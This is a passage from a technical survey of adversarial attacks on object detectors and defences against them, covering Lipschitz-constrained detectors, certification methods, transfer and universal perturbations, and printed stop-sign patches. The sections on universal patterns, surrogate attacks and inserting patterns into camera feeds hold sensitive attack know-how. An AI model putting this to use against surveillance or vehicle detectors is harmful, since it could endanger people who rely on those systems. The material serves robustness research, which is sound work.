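$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\, \|\delta\|_\infty$$

The VOC images measure 300 by 300 pixels with three color values each, so $n$ is 270,000 and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 520. An l2 budget of 3 therefore includes every perturbation that changes no value by more than 3/520, or about 1.5/255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 16.3, more than five times as much. At that norm, even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees the order of two scores only if they differ by more than 23.

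On KITTI and LARD the difference is larger, because the images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, an l2 budget of 1 covers all l-infinity perturbations only up to 0.14/255, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 55.6. An attacker can still do damage with an l2 budget of 1 by concentrating it on a small area. Spread over a pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 100 high, it changes every value by about 2 brightness levels. The KITTI scores are good evidence of robustness to such concentrated changes, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who can change the whole image by 8 levels.

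A rough comparison with adversarial training is not encouraging for LipSSD. The SSD that Li and colleagues trained from a robust backbone has a clean VOC score similar to LipSSD's, 58.2, and scores 25.2 under a class-loss attack at 8/255. LipSSD scores 16.6 under attack at a budget that covers only 1.5/255. The attacks differ and neither budget contains the other, but nothing in the results suggests that LipSSD's constraint alone would make a detector robust at 8/255.

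The design also works on FCOS. On KITTI, a constrained FCOS had a clean mAP of 74.7 and kept 69.0 under the class-loss attack, compared with 78.7 and 35.1 for the ordinary version. On LARD, the constraint lowered clean mAP by 7.7 points and raised the lowest score under attack from 2.2 to 37.4. YOLO is harder to constrain because of some of the modules in its backbone, and detection transformers are harder because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention is an unsolved problem.

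Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the trained detector runs at the usual speed because its weights fit into ordinary convolutions. *LipSSD* reports only white-box attacks, so it doesn't rule out masked gradients, although the orthogonal layers are designed to keep gradients from shrinking. In its example images, perturbations that create false cars on KITTI concentrate around car-like structures, whereas those that fool the ordinary SSD look mostly unstructured. The detector may therefore rely less on fragile features, but a few images aren't enough to establish this.

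### Does the constraint add to adversarial training?

*LipSSD* also trained both kinds of detector with Zhang and Wang's MTD method, using an l2 budget of 1, and tested them on VOC at a budget of 5. The test budget covers l-infinity changes up to about 2.5/255.

| Detector | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
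| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Without adversarial training, the constrained detector loses almost all its accuracy at this perturbation budget. With it, the constrained detector outperforms the ordinary one by up to 15 points on the four attacks that MTD did not train against, and does slightly worse on the two that it did. *LipSSD* concludes that the constraint and adversarial training complement each other.

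But the lowest score is 15.1 for the ordinary SSD with MTD and 13.2 for the constrained one. The constraint makes performance more even across attacks, but it doesn't help against an attacker who picks the most effective one. Leaving out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using averages over a batch of images, helped far more. An SSD trained with MTD that included this layer scored only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the class-loss attack.

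### Why detectors are harder to certify than classifiers

Attacks give only upper bounds on accuracy under perturbation. A certificate proves that some property of the output holds for every perturbation in a stated set. For a classifier, the property is simply that the top class stays the same.

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length can change, so a certificate must guarantee that no allowed perturbation removes a box or adds one from among thousands of candidates. It must also guarantee that each box keeps its class and still overlaps the true box enough. This overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is not a linear function of the box coordinates, but most verification tools deal with linear properties.

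NMS also makes this difficult because a small change in scores can change which boxes remain. Suppose two overlapping boxes on the same pedestrian have confidences of 0.70 and 0.68, and IoUs with the true box of 0.8 and 0.45. NMS keeps the first. If a proof shows only that no confidence can change by more than 0.02, the two could still swap order, and NMS would then keep the second box, which overlaps the true box too little to count as correct. A certificate therefore has to cover every order the scores could take.

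The networks are also very large. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate that even basic methods for tracking the range of every value through a YOLO network could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

### Median smoothing

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoided these obstacles by treating the detector as a black box. They add random noise to the image many times, run the detector on every noisy copy, and report the median of each box coordinate. They certify only this smoothed detector, and the original remains as fragile as before.

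Consider the left edge of one box. Let $f(x)$ be its position for image $x$, and let $h_p(x)$ be the position that a share $p$ of the noisy copies do not exceed, so $h_{0.5}$ is the median. The noise $G$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. For every perturbation with an l2 norm below $\epsilon$,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

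where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that the attacker only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy images. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the probability of any outcome can change only by a limited amount.

Chiang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.36 and $\sigma$ to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 1.44, which gives $\underline{p}$ = 0.075 and $\overline{p}$ = 0.925. Suppose the noisy copies place a box's left edge at a median of pixel 208, with 7.5% of them placing it below pixel 200 and 7.5% above pixel 217. Then no perturbation within the budget can move the median below 200 or above 217.

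The mean would give a much weaker guarantee. If the detector places the edge on the wrong side of the picture in a few noisy copies, the mean can shift a long way, so its limits depend on the full range of possible values. In an image 416 pixels wide, a mean of 208 could only be certified to stay between about 31 and 385, however close the predicted edge positions are across the noisy copies.

Since no one can compute the exact percentiles, Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies and widen the limits enough to be 99.999% confident in each. This moves the upper limit from the 1,850th of the 2,000 sorted values to roughly the 1,900th. They treat class labels as a fifth coordinate, whose upper and lower limits must be equal. To find the worst overlap, they combine the limits for the four box coordinates in all 16 possible ways and take the lowest IoU.

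The remaining problem is matching boxes between copies. If the detector misses the first object in the list in one copy, every later box moves up a place, and the statistics mix a car's coordinates with a dog's. Chiang and colleagues therefore group boxes by class and by position in a three-by-three grid, then sort them by location within each group. They fill missing entries with infinity, so the upper limits for a place in the list are finite only if about 95% of the copies have a box there.

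An image-cleaning network in front of the detector makes the detections on the copies more consistent. Without it, the smoothed AP50 drops to 9.49 and the certified AP50 to 0.44. The COCO results below include this network.

| Detector | Original AP50 | Smoothed AP50, clean images | Certified AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

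Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP50 on clean images by almost 17 points and makes each detection take 2,000 times as much computation. It guarantees an AP50 of at least about 4 under bounded perturbations, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but that is too low to be useful.

The true worst case may be much better than 4. Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with DAG for 20 steps and lowered its recall by only 1.1%. They concluded that the bound is probably loose, which is likely because the method bounds each coordinate separately and counts every possible false detection. However, their attack may have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies of the image.

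### Bounding the overlap directly

Formal verification certifies the original network instead of a smoothed one, and its guarantees are deterministic. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed such a method at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. They described it in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024) and presented it in 2025 under the name VerifIoU.

The method first calculates how far each box coordinate can move. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP treats the units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels, so the ranges become wider than necessary at every layer. CROWN, a slower technique, uses linear bounds that preserve some of these dependencies.

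The second step turns the coordinate ranges into a lower bound on IoU, and this is the paper's main contribution. Take a true box of 100 by 100 pixels, and suppose each edge of the predicted box may lie up to 10 pixels from the true one. Ordinary interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible intersection, 80 by 80, with the largest possible predicted box, 120 by 120:

$$\frac{6{,}400}{10{,}000 + 14{,}400 - 6{,}400} \approx 0.36$$

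No single box has both properties. Cohen and colleagues show that IoU always falls as any one coordinate moves away from its true value, regardless of the other coordinates. The minimum IoU is therefore at the ends of the ranges, and here it is 0.64, for the 80 by 80 box. If the required overlap is 0.5, the exact bound certifies this detection but the naive one doesn't.

The method was tested on 40 simulated images of one airport's runway. The figures are the share of boxes certified to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 when every pixel value may change by up to the amount shown, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

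| Method | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, naive IoU bound | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| CROWN, exact IoU bound | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |

A box may be robust even without a certificate, because the calculated coordinate ranges may be too wide to prove it. IBP alone certified nothing. Proofs were more successful for changes in lighting, because brightening the whole image is only one of the many changes an attacker can make. Cohen and colleagues certified 66.7% of boxes for brightness changes of up to 0.008, or about 2 levels.

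The network in these tests is tiny, with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It outputs only four coordinates, with no confidence score or NMS, so it can't fail by reporting no runway or more than one. Newer verifiers extend such bounds to SSD and YOLOv3, but only for images with a single object.

According to *LipSSD*, Nirala and Sarkar used IBP both to train and to certify a modified YOLOv2 in *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (ICIP 2025). IBP training rewards a network for keeping its ranges narrow, so IBP may be useful here even though it failed on Cohen and colleagues' network. The certificates cover l-infinity perturbations of runway images cropped to 128 by 128 pixels, which have one twenty-fifth as many values as 640 by 640 images. *LipSSD* doesn't give the perturbation budget or the share of detections certified, but it says that formal methods can't yet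 handle large detectors and datasets.

### Guarantees against random perturbations

Liu and colleagues cover complete, unmodified YOLO models from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, including NMS, but they don't guarantee robustness to the worst-case perturbation. For each object, they run the detector on 37,000 random perturbations and estimate the range of its outputs. An optimisation program then checks whether NMS would keep a correct box for every output in that range. If so, they can state with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random perturbations within the budget (1/255 or 2/255) make the object disappear.

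An attacker would look in the remaining 2%, since PGD can find perturbations that random sampling would almost never hit. Liu and colleagues found that 390 of 527 objects survived a million random perturbations of YOLO11x at 1/255, and doubling the budget to 2/255 reduced that number only to 379. At 1/255, their certified minimum IoU differed from the lowest IoU that PGD achieved by 0.49 on average. An attack that pushes the overlap below the certified minimum doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to sensor noise and similar accidents.

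### How far the proofs are from the attacks

Each guarantee holds for every perturbation within the l-infinity budget in the last column below. The median smoothing budget assumes YOLOv3 inputs of 416 by 416 pixels.

| Work | Detector | Result | Budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Smoothed YOLOv3 | Certified AP50 of 4.21 on COCO | 0.13/255 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Six-layer runway network | 97.2% of boxes certified | 0.10/255 |
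| Cohen and colleagues | Six-layer runway network | 27.8% of boxes certified | 0.20/255 |
| Liu and colleagues | YOLO11x | At most 2% of random perturbations hide a certified object | None |

The usual attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are about 20 and 40 times the largest of these. An image stored in whole brightness levels can't change by 0.2 levels, so the runway certificates at these small budgets cover no altered version of such an image at the network's input size. The l2 certificate covers a little more, because a perturbation with a norm of 0.36 can change about 8,400 of the image's 519,000 values by one level each.

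More computing power alone won't extend median smoothing to the usual budgets. At 8/255, the l2 norm of a perturbation of a 416 by 416 image can reach 22.6. Keeping the same percentiles as before would require noise with a standard deviation of 15.7, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even at 4/255, the standard deviation would have to be 7.8. No detector could find a pedestrian under that much noise, so a useful certificate at these budgets will need a different method, possibly one that starts from constrained networks such as LipSSD.

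## What would an attacker need in practice?

The attackers who reduce an undefended detector's accuracy to almost zero know the model's weights, can change pixel values after the camera has captured the image, and have time to compute a new perturbation for every image. Few real attackers have all three advantages. The experiments below suggest that not knowing the weights weakens an attack most, and that a precomputed pattern recovers much of the effect lost when there is no time to compute one for each image. An attacker who can't change the pixels can still use printed objects, but the pattern then has to be visible.

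### Attacking without the weights

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, list ways to obtain the weights of a military detector. An insider at a partner organisation could copy them, someone could intercept them while several parties train a model together, and an enemy could extract them from hardware. They consider a successful white-box attack on a well-secured system unlikely, though its consequences could be severe.

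An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with EBAD, an attack designed for this situation, on seven detectors and 500 COCO images, using a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. They used each detector as both surrogate and victim, which gave 49 pairs, including seven that matched a detector with itself. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP lost, apparently at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The noise figures come from a separate test on 5,000 images.

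| Victim | Attack with its own weights | Average over six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 to 4.1 |

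On average, perturbations computed on another detector did at most about twice as much damage as random noise with the same budget. The YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost the most accuracy when the attack used its own weights and the least when the perturbations came from other detectors, so white-box scores don't show which detector is safest against an attacker without the weights.

These figures probably underestimate how well attacks can transfer. EBAD tries to change labels, and even with the victim's own weights it removed less than half of the mAP, whereas strong white-box attacks remove nearly all of it. Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD's average change shrank from about 10 brightness levels to about 5 after the first few steps, so it left much of its budget unused. Their versions of other attacks may be weak too. Their reimplementation of TOG's vanishing attack left YOLOv3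 with an mAP of 32.1 on COCO, while Chow and colleagues reported 0.51 with a smaller budget.

An attacker can improve the odds by attacking several surrogates at once. The perturbation then lowers a weighted sum of their losses,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{L}_m(x+\delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the attack loss on surrogate $m$ and $\alpha_m$ its weight. A pattern that fools several different detectors is more likely to fool another one. When Nguyen and colleagues went from two surrogates to four, the share of mAP that DETR lost on the full 5,000 images rose from 16.6% to 25.5%.

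Newer detectors lost much less. With four surrogates, the large version of RTMDet, a recent one-stage detector, lost 9.9%, and a version of Grounding DINO, which learned from images paired with text, lost 6.1%. RTMDet was weaker on small objects, where it lost 23% of its average precision, compared with 8% on large ones.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that modern detectors may be more robust, but all four surrogates were older designs, so the perturbations may have been poorly suited to newer ones. Including GLIP, a newer detector, in a pair of surrogates did not strengthen the attack much. Detectors that resist transferred perturbations can still be vulnerable to an attacker who has their weights, and large detection transformers lose almost all their accuracy under such an attack.

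### Does it help to know the backbone?

Many detectors share a backbone type, and an attacker may be able to guess which one a product uses. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, using surrogates with the same backbone made attacks more effective on average against RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, and FCOS, but not DETR. RetinaNet lost 13.6% of its mAP when the surrogates shared its ResNet-50 backbone and 8.6% when they had other backbones. The corresponding losses were 11.0% and 8.9% for Faster R-CNN, 7.1% and 6.2% for FCOS, and 7.8% and 7.9% for DETR.

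Li and colleagues found a clearer effect among adversarially trained detectors. Their Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone had an AP50 of 55.4 on clean COCO images. At a budget of 4/255, perturbations from three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones lowered its AP50 to between 41.0 and 42.6. Perturbations from an FCOS, which had the same ConvNeXt-T backbone but a different detection head, lowered it to 36.3, and a white-box attack using the detector's own weights lowered it to 32.4. An attacker with the right backbone and the wrong detection head therefore caused over 80% of the white-box attack's drop in AP50, and an attacker with the wrong backbone still caused more than half.

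That is a much higher share than in most of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs, but it doesn't show that adversarial training makes a detector more vulnerable to transferred attacks, because the two studies used different attacks. Li and colleagues' detectors with the same backbone type also shared more than an architecture, since they started from the same released weights and training changed those weights slowly.

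Commercial detectors might share weights in a similar way, because training from scratch is expensive. The evidence is thin, but van Lier and colleagues did start their vehicle detector from YOLOv3 weights trained on COCO. An attacker could use the public weights as a surrogate for such a detector. Van Lier and colleagues note that using open-source models makes an attack easier to create, but that its effectiveness is unknown because there are so many different models.

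### Asking the detector instead

An attacker who can run the detector but can't see inside it could, in principle, estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how a confidence score changes. For a 640 by 640 colour image, a single gradient would take 1,228,800 queries, or more than 11 hours at 30 images per second. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help, or use the detector's outputs to adjust a perturbation computed on surrogate models.

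Nguyen and colleagues report that some studies allowed 5,000 to 100,000 queries. They call this impractical because a defender could easily detect so many queries, and they allowed only ten in their own tests. At 30 queries per second, 100,000 take less than an hour. An online service could notice them, but an attacker who has bought the camera can test it at home, where nobody is monitoring the queries. The attacker's harder problem may be that a finished product often shows only a warning or an alarm and hides the confidence scores that make these attacks efficient.

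Nguyen and colleagues used so few queries that their results don't show what an attacker could achieve with many more. In a test where the attacker had the victim model's weights, extra queries did little for EBAD, which removed 24.3% of Faster R-CNN's mAP with one query and 22.4% with ten. An attacker using PRFA, an older query attack, also needs to know the detector's architecture.

### Attacking without time for each image

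Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack takes 0.37 seconds per image on YOLOv3, which is fewer than three images per second. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 2 to 3 images per second are enough to detect people walking through an area, but fast objects such as cars require at least 10. The attack could therefore be barely fast enough for a surveillance camera with a low frame rate, but it would be too slow for a traffic camera.

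A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker computes one pattern $\eta$ in advance and adds it to every image. TOG's universal attack takes a training image, adds the current pattern, and moves the pattern a little further towards an empty output:

$$\eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left( \eta - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{x} \mathcal{L}(x+\eta;\, \emptyset, W) \right),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon \right)$$

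It then does the same with the next image. Each step changes a value by 0.0001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so reaching the limit of 0.031 takes at least 310 steps. Changes that help on one image and hurt on the next cancel out, while changes that help on most images build up. Chow and colleagues used 12,800 training images and up to 50 passes through them. Training the pattern against one YOLOv3 model took 8 hours, and adding it to an image then took 1.4 milliseconds.

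The price is a weaker attack. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the same budget for both attacks.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean mAP | Vanishing, computed per image | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
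| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

The universal pattern reduced YOLOv3 to 17% of its original mAP on VOC, but SSD512 only to 58%. Since mislabelling attacks hurt both SSD detectors more than vanishing attacks did, a universal pattern designed to cause wrong labels might have worked better on them.

Chow and colleagues computed each of these patterns with the victim's own weights. They tested transfer to other detectors on a single photograph of a person on a bicycle, where the universal pattern for SSD300 also disrupted SSD512 and both versions of YOLOv3. One photograph is too little evidence to say how often such transfer would happen.

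### One pattern for many vehicles

Van Lier and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how far a universal pattern generalises. The pattern is a faint perturbation of the whole image, although they call it a "patch". They used TOG against a YOLOv3 that they had trained on videos of nine military and civilian vehicles, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. The cameras recorded in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night.

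They first varied the budget on the daytime infrared videos. All mAP figures for this study use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Budget | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 7/255 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

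At a budget of 4/255, the detector kept about two thirds of its mAP, and its precision and recall were no worse than without the pattern. Attacks computed for each image had reduced other detectors' mAP to almost zero at that budget, so a universal pattern evidently needs a larger one. Recall was higher at 6/255 than at 5/255, even though the larger budget allows every pattern that the smaller one does, so the figures also reflect how well each pattern was optimized.

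Van Lier and colleagues chose 8/255 for the remaining tests because larger changes were easier to see. They trained one pattern only on vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. Average mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the results for the individual distances range from 78% to 100%, with a median of about 90%. The complete loss at 4,500 metres means little, because the detector's mAP there was only 0.10 without the pattern. Random noise within the same limit lowered mAP by less than 1%, and a randomly shuffled version of the pattern lowered it by 16%.

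The attacker doesn't need pictures of the exact vehicle they want to hide. A second pattern, trained on one armoured vehicle and one SUV, worked on the seven other vehicles, reducing mAP by an average of 97% in daytime infrared. Patterns trained the same way for the other recordings reduced it by 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light.

The patterns were much less effective on kinds of recording they weren't trained on. One trained on daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39% at night and 29% in visible light. One trained on visible light reduced it by only 7% on daytime infrared and 2% at night. Van Lier and colleagues treat this as a test across sensors and times of day, but they had trained a separate detector for each kind of recording, so the detector's weights apparently changed along with the images.

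The result is relevant to attackers who rely on public weights because all three detectors started from the same COCO weights. They also followed the same training procedure, yet patterns lost most of their effect when moved from one detector to another. Differences in the images could explain much of this loss. A cleaner test would train two detectors from the same public weights on similar images, then apply a pattern made for one to the other.

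### Getting between the camera and the detector

An attacker with a finished pattern still has to add it to the images. Van Lier and colleagues note that this requires access to the detector's input, such as the camera hardware or its output stream, but not to the model. They suggest that an attacker could get in through an over-the-air update, a supply-chain weakness or physical access during maintenance. They skipped this step in their experiments by adding the patterns to recorded video frames.

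A live feed may be harder to attack. If the camera compresses the video or the software resizes it after the attacker has added the pattern, the pattern will lose some of its fine detail. An attacker can avoid this by inserting the pattern just before the detector, but that requires deeper access to the system.

An attacker who controls the feed could also replace it with an old recording or switch it off. A faint perturbation is useful mainly when a person is watching the same video. In van Lier and colleagues' scenario, an operator checks both the camera images and the detector's output, so the attack must hide vehicles from the detector without making the picture look wrong.

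They admit that a trained operator might still notice the pattern. An operator might become suspicious if the detector stopped reporting anything, even ordinary cars and people. The pattern adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, which could show up in a frequency analysis of the image or make losslessly compressed files larger. Because a universal pattern is the same in every frame, averaging many frames of a changing scene might reveal it.

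A sticker on the camera is a cruder alternative that needs no access to the software. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes such an attack on traffic-sign detection. The attack's creators also ran tests on a Tesla Model X. The attacker still has to reach the camera, but the sticker then affects every image the camera takes.

### Do printed stop signs fool detectors?

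Most people who might want to fool a car's detector can't access its camera or software. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker controls only objects in front of the camera (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). In 2017 it was unclear whether altering such objects would fool a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had fooled an image classifier with altered stop signs, but they had cropped each picture to the sign first.

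*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in their standard configurations, still recognised these signs. The paper argued that this was to be expected because a detector has to find the sign itself and its bounding box is never exact, so the pattern reaches the network at unpredictable positions and sizes. The pattern would also have to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and light. The paper concluded that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

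Some of the same researchers provided the evidence within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 videos to compute a pattern, five to decide when to stop computing and five to test the result. At each step, they digitally pasted the current pattern onto the sign in every training frame, matching the perspective and brightness. They then changed the pattern by one brightness level to lower the highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged over all frames. They repeated this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

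Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change to a single image was enough to fool Faster R-CNN, but a pattern that worked across distances and angles had to be large and obvious. Penalizing differences from a normal stop sign changed how the pattern looked without making it faint. They made three such patterns, all of which worked when pasted into videos. When they stuck printed versions on a real sign and drove past, the first two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, though they suspect that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

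Eykholt and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for printing. It minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(M\delta) + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{s,b} P_{\text{stop}}(s,b) \right]$$

The mask $M$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to the sign. The first term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas of colour. The second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$ of any grid cell $s$, averaged over scenes in which the sign appears at random positions and rotations. YOLOv2 has 1,805 such boxes, and the attack has to keep the probability low in all of them.

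Smoothness matters because a distant sign covers few pixels. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the network receives images 608 pixels wide, a 30-inch sign 30 feet away is about 44 pixels across. A printed detail one centimetre wide covers little more than half a pixel and blurs into its surroundings. The first patterns, made without the total variation term, were pixelated and failed more often at a distance.

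Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster covering the whole sign and two rectangular stickers. They filmed while approaching from 30 feet and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign. They computed the patterns using YOLOv2's weights and tested whether they transferred to Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Pattern | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
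| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results show that a printed pattern can fool a detector, but the percentages are rough. Each comes from about 210 to 250 frames filmed over several seconds, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. The tables also have no row for an unaltered sign, so they don't show how often the detectors would have missed the sign anyway. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which reported only boxes scoring at least 80%, so a small drop in confidence could have counted as a miss.

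The attacks failed more often in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles. The stickers also stopped working when part of the sign left the frame. In preliminary tests of the opposite attack, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

Fooling a detector with a physical object is much harder than changing pixels, as the sceptics argued. Their own later patterns were large and visible. So were those in *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, which describes its patterns as overt and likely to catch a person's eye. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* explains that the patterns are visible because the camera has to be able to capture them. They stand out on traffic signs, which have plain, uniform surfaces. The survey also describes SLAP, an attack that uses light and could leave less evidence on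 the sign than a poster.

Newer detectors have not made the problem disappear, as the 2026 patch experiments on YOLOv10 described earlier show.

### Why a patch is a different threat

A patch can change pixels by any amount within a small area, while an l-infinity perturbation makes small changes across the whole image. In a 640 by 640 image, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 2.4% of the area, or 30,000 colour values, and can change a mid-grey value by about 127 levels. An l-infinity perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can change all 1,228,800 values, but each by at most 8 levels.

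| | Values changed | Largest change per value | Total possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on mid-grey | 30,000 | 127 | 3.8 million |
| Whole image at 8/255 | 1,228,800 | 8 | 9.8 million |

If the detector responded linearly and equally to every value, the patch could move a score about 40% as far as the whole-image perturbation. It could move the score further if it covered an area with large gradients. Real detectors don't respond linearly to changes of 127 levels, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how two different attacks can both be powerful.

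Almost no perturbation belongs to both groups, because a typical patch exceeds the limit of 8 levels and a whole-image perturbation changes pixels outside the patch. A proof that a detector withstands one kind of attack therefore doesn't cover the other. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two patch attacks to the l-infinity budget they used for other attacks, the patches stopped working.

A defence against patches may not work against small perturbations, and vice versa. A program that finds and blanks out suspicious rectangles might stop a patch, but it would find nothing to blank out in an image with a faint perturbation everywhere. In the other direction, *ShapeShifter* called it unclear whether adversarial training would help against large, visible patterns. In the more recent PBCAT experiments described earlier, training against l-infinity attacks helped Faster R-CNN detect people wearing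 patches but made FCOS worse at it.

### Are small perturbations a realistic threat?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that much of this research has little to do with what attackers would do. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. All of these take less skill than computing an adversarial perturbation. Self-driving cars must cope with such cases anyway, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack the signs they should have.

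Ordinary errors also matter. *ShapeShifter* shows COCO photographs in which a detector misidentifies stop signs that have graffiti, stickers or text in another language but that a person would easily recognise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* therefore questions whether a model that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on real, unaltered signs would be an improvement. Adversarial training presents a similar trade-off, since it lowers clean AP50 on COCO by 10 points or more.

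This objection is convincing for a car's forward camera. An attacker who can write to the camera feed has many easier ways to cause harm, and an attacker without that access has no use for a change of 8 levels in every pixel. The objection is weaker where a person might notice a crude attack, as in van Lier and colleagues' scenario. It also doesn't apply when attackers supply the images themselves. Someone who uploads a photograph to a service that scans it with a detector controls every pixel, and may need the picture to look normal to other users.

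Small perturbations are also useful as a test, even if nobody uses them in an attack. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, including transferring a perturbation or adding a universal one. If a detector keeps most of its accuracy under the strongest white-box attack within a budget, weaker attackers with the same budget can't do more damage. A white-box score near zero is much less informative about weaker attackers, because an undefended detector may lose all of its mAP to a white-box attack but only a tenth of it to a transferred one.

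The tests also measure how sensitive a detector is to changes that shouldn't matter. A person still sees the pedestrian after pixel values change by up to 8 levels, so a detector that misses the pedestrian must be relying on something the person isn't. Physical attacks exploit the same sensitivity. Lu and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues both followed the gradient of a detection score, as PGD does, and added the constraints of printing and viewing. But a low score under an l-infinity attack isn't enough to predict how often a printed attack will work, because that also depends on distance, light and how much of the pattern the camera captures.

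## What follows for deploying a detector that someone may want to defeat?

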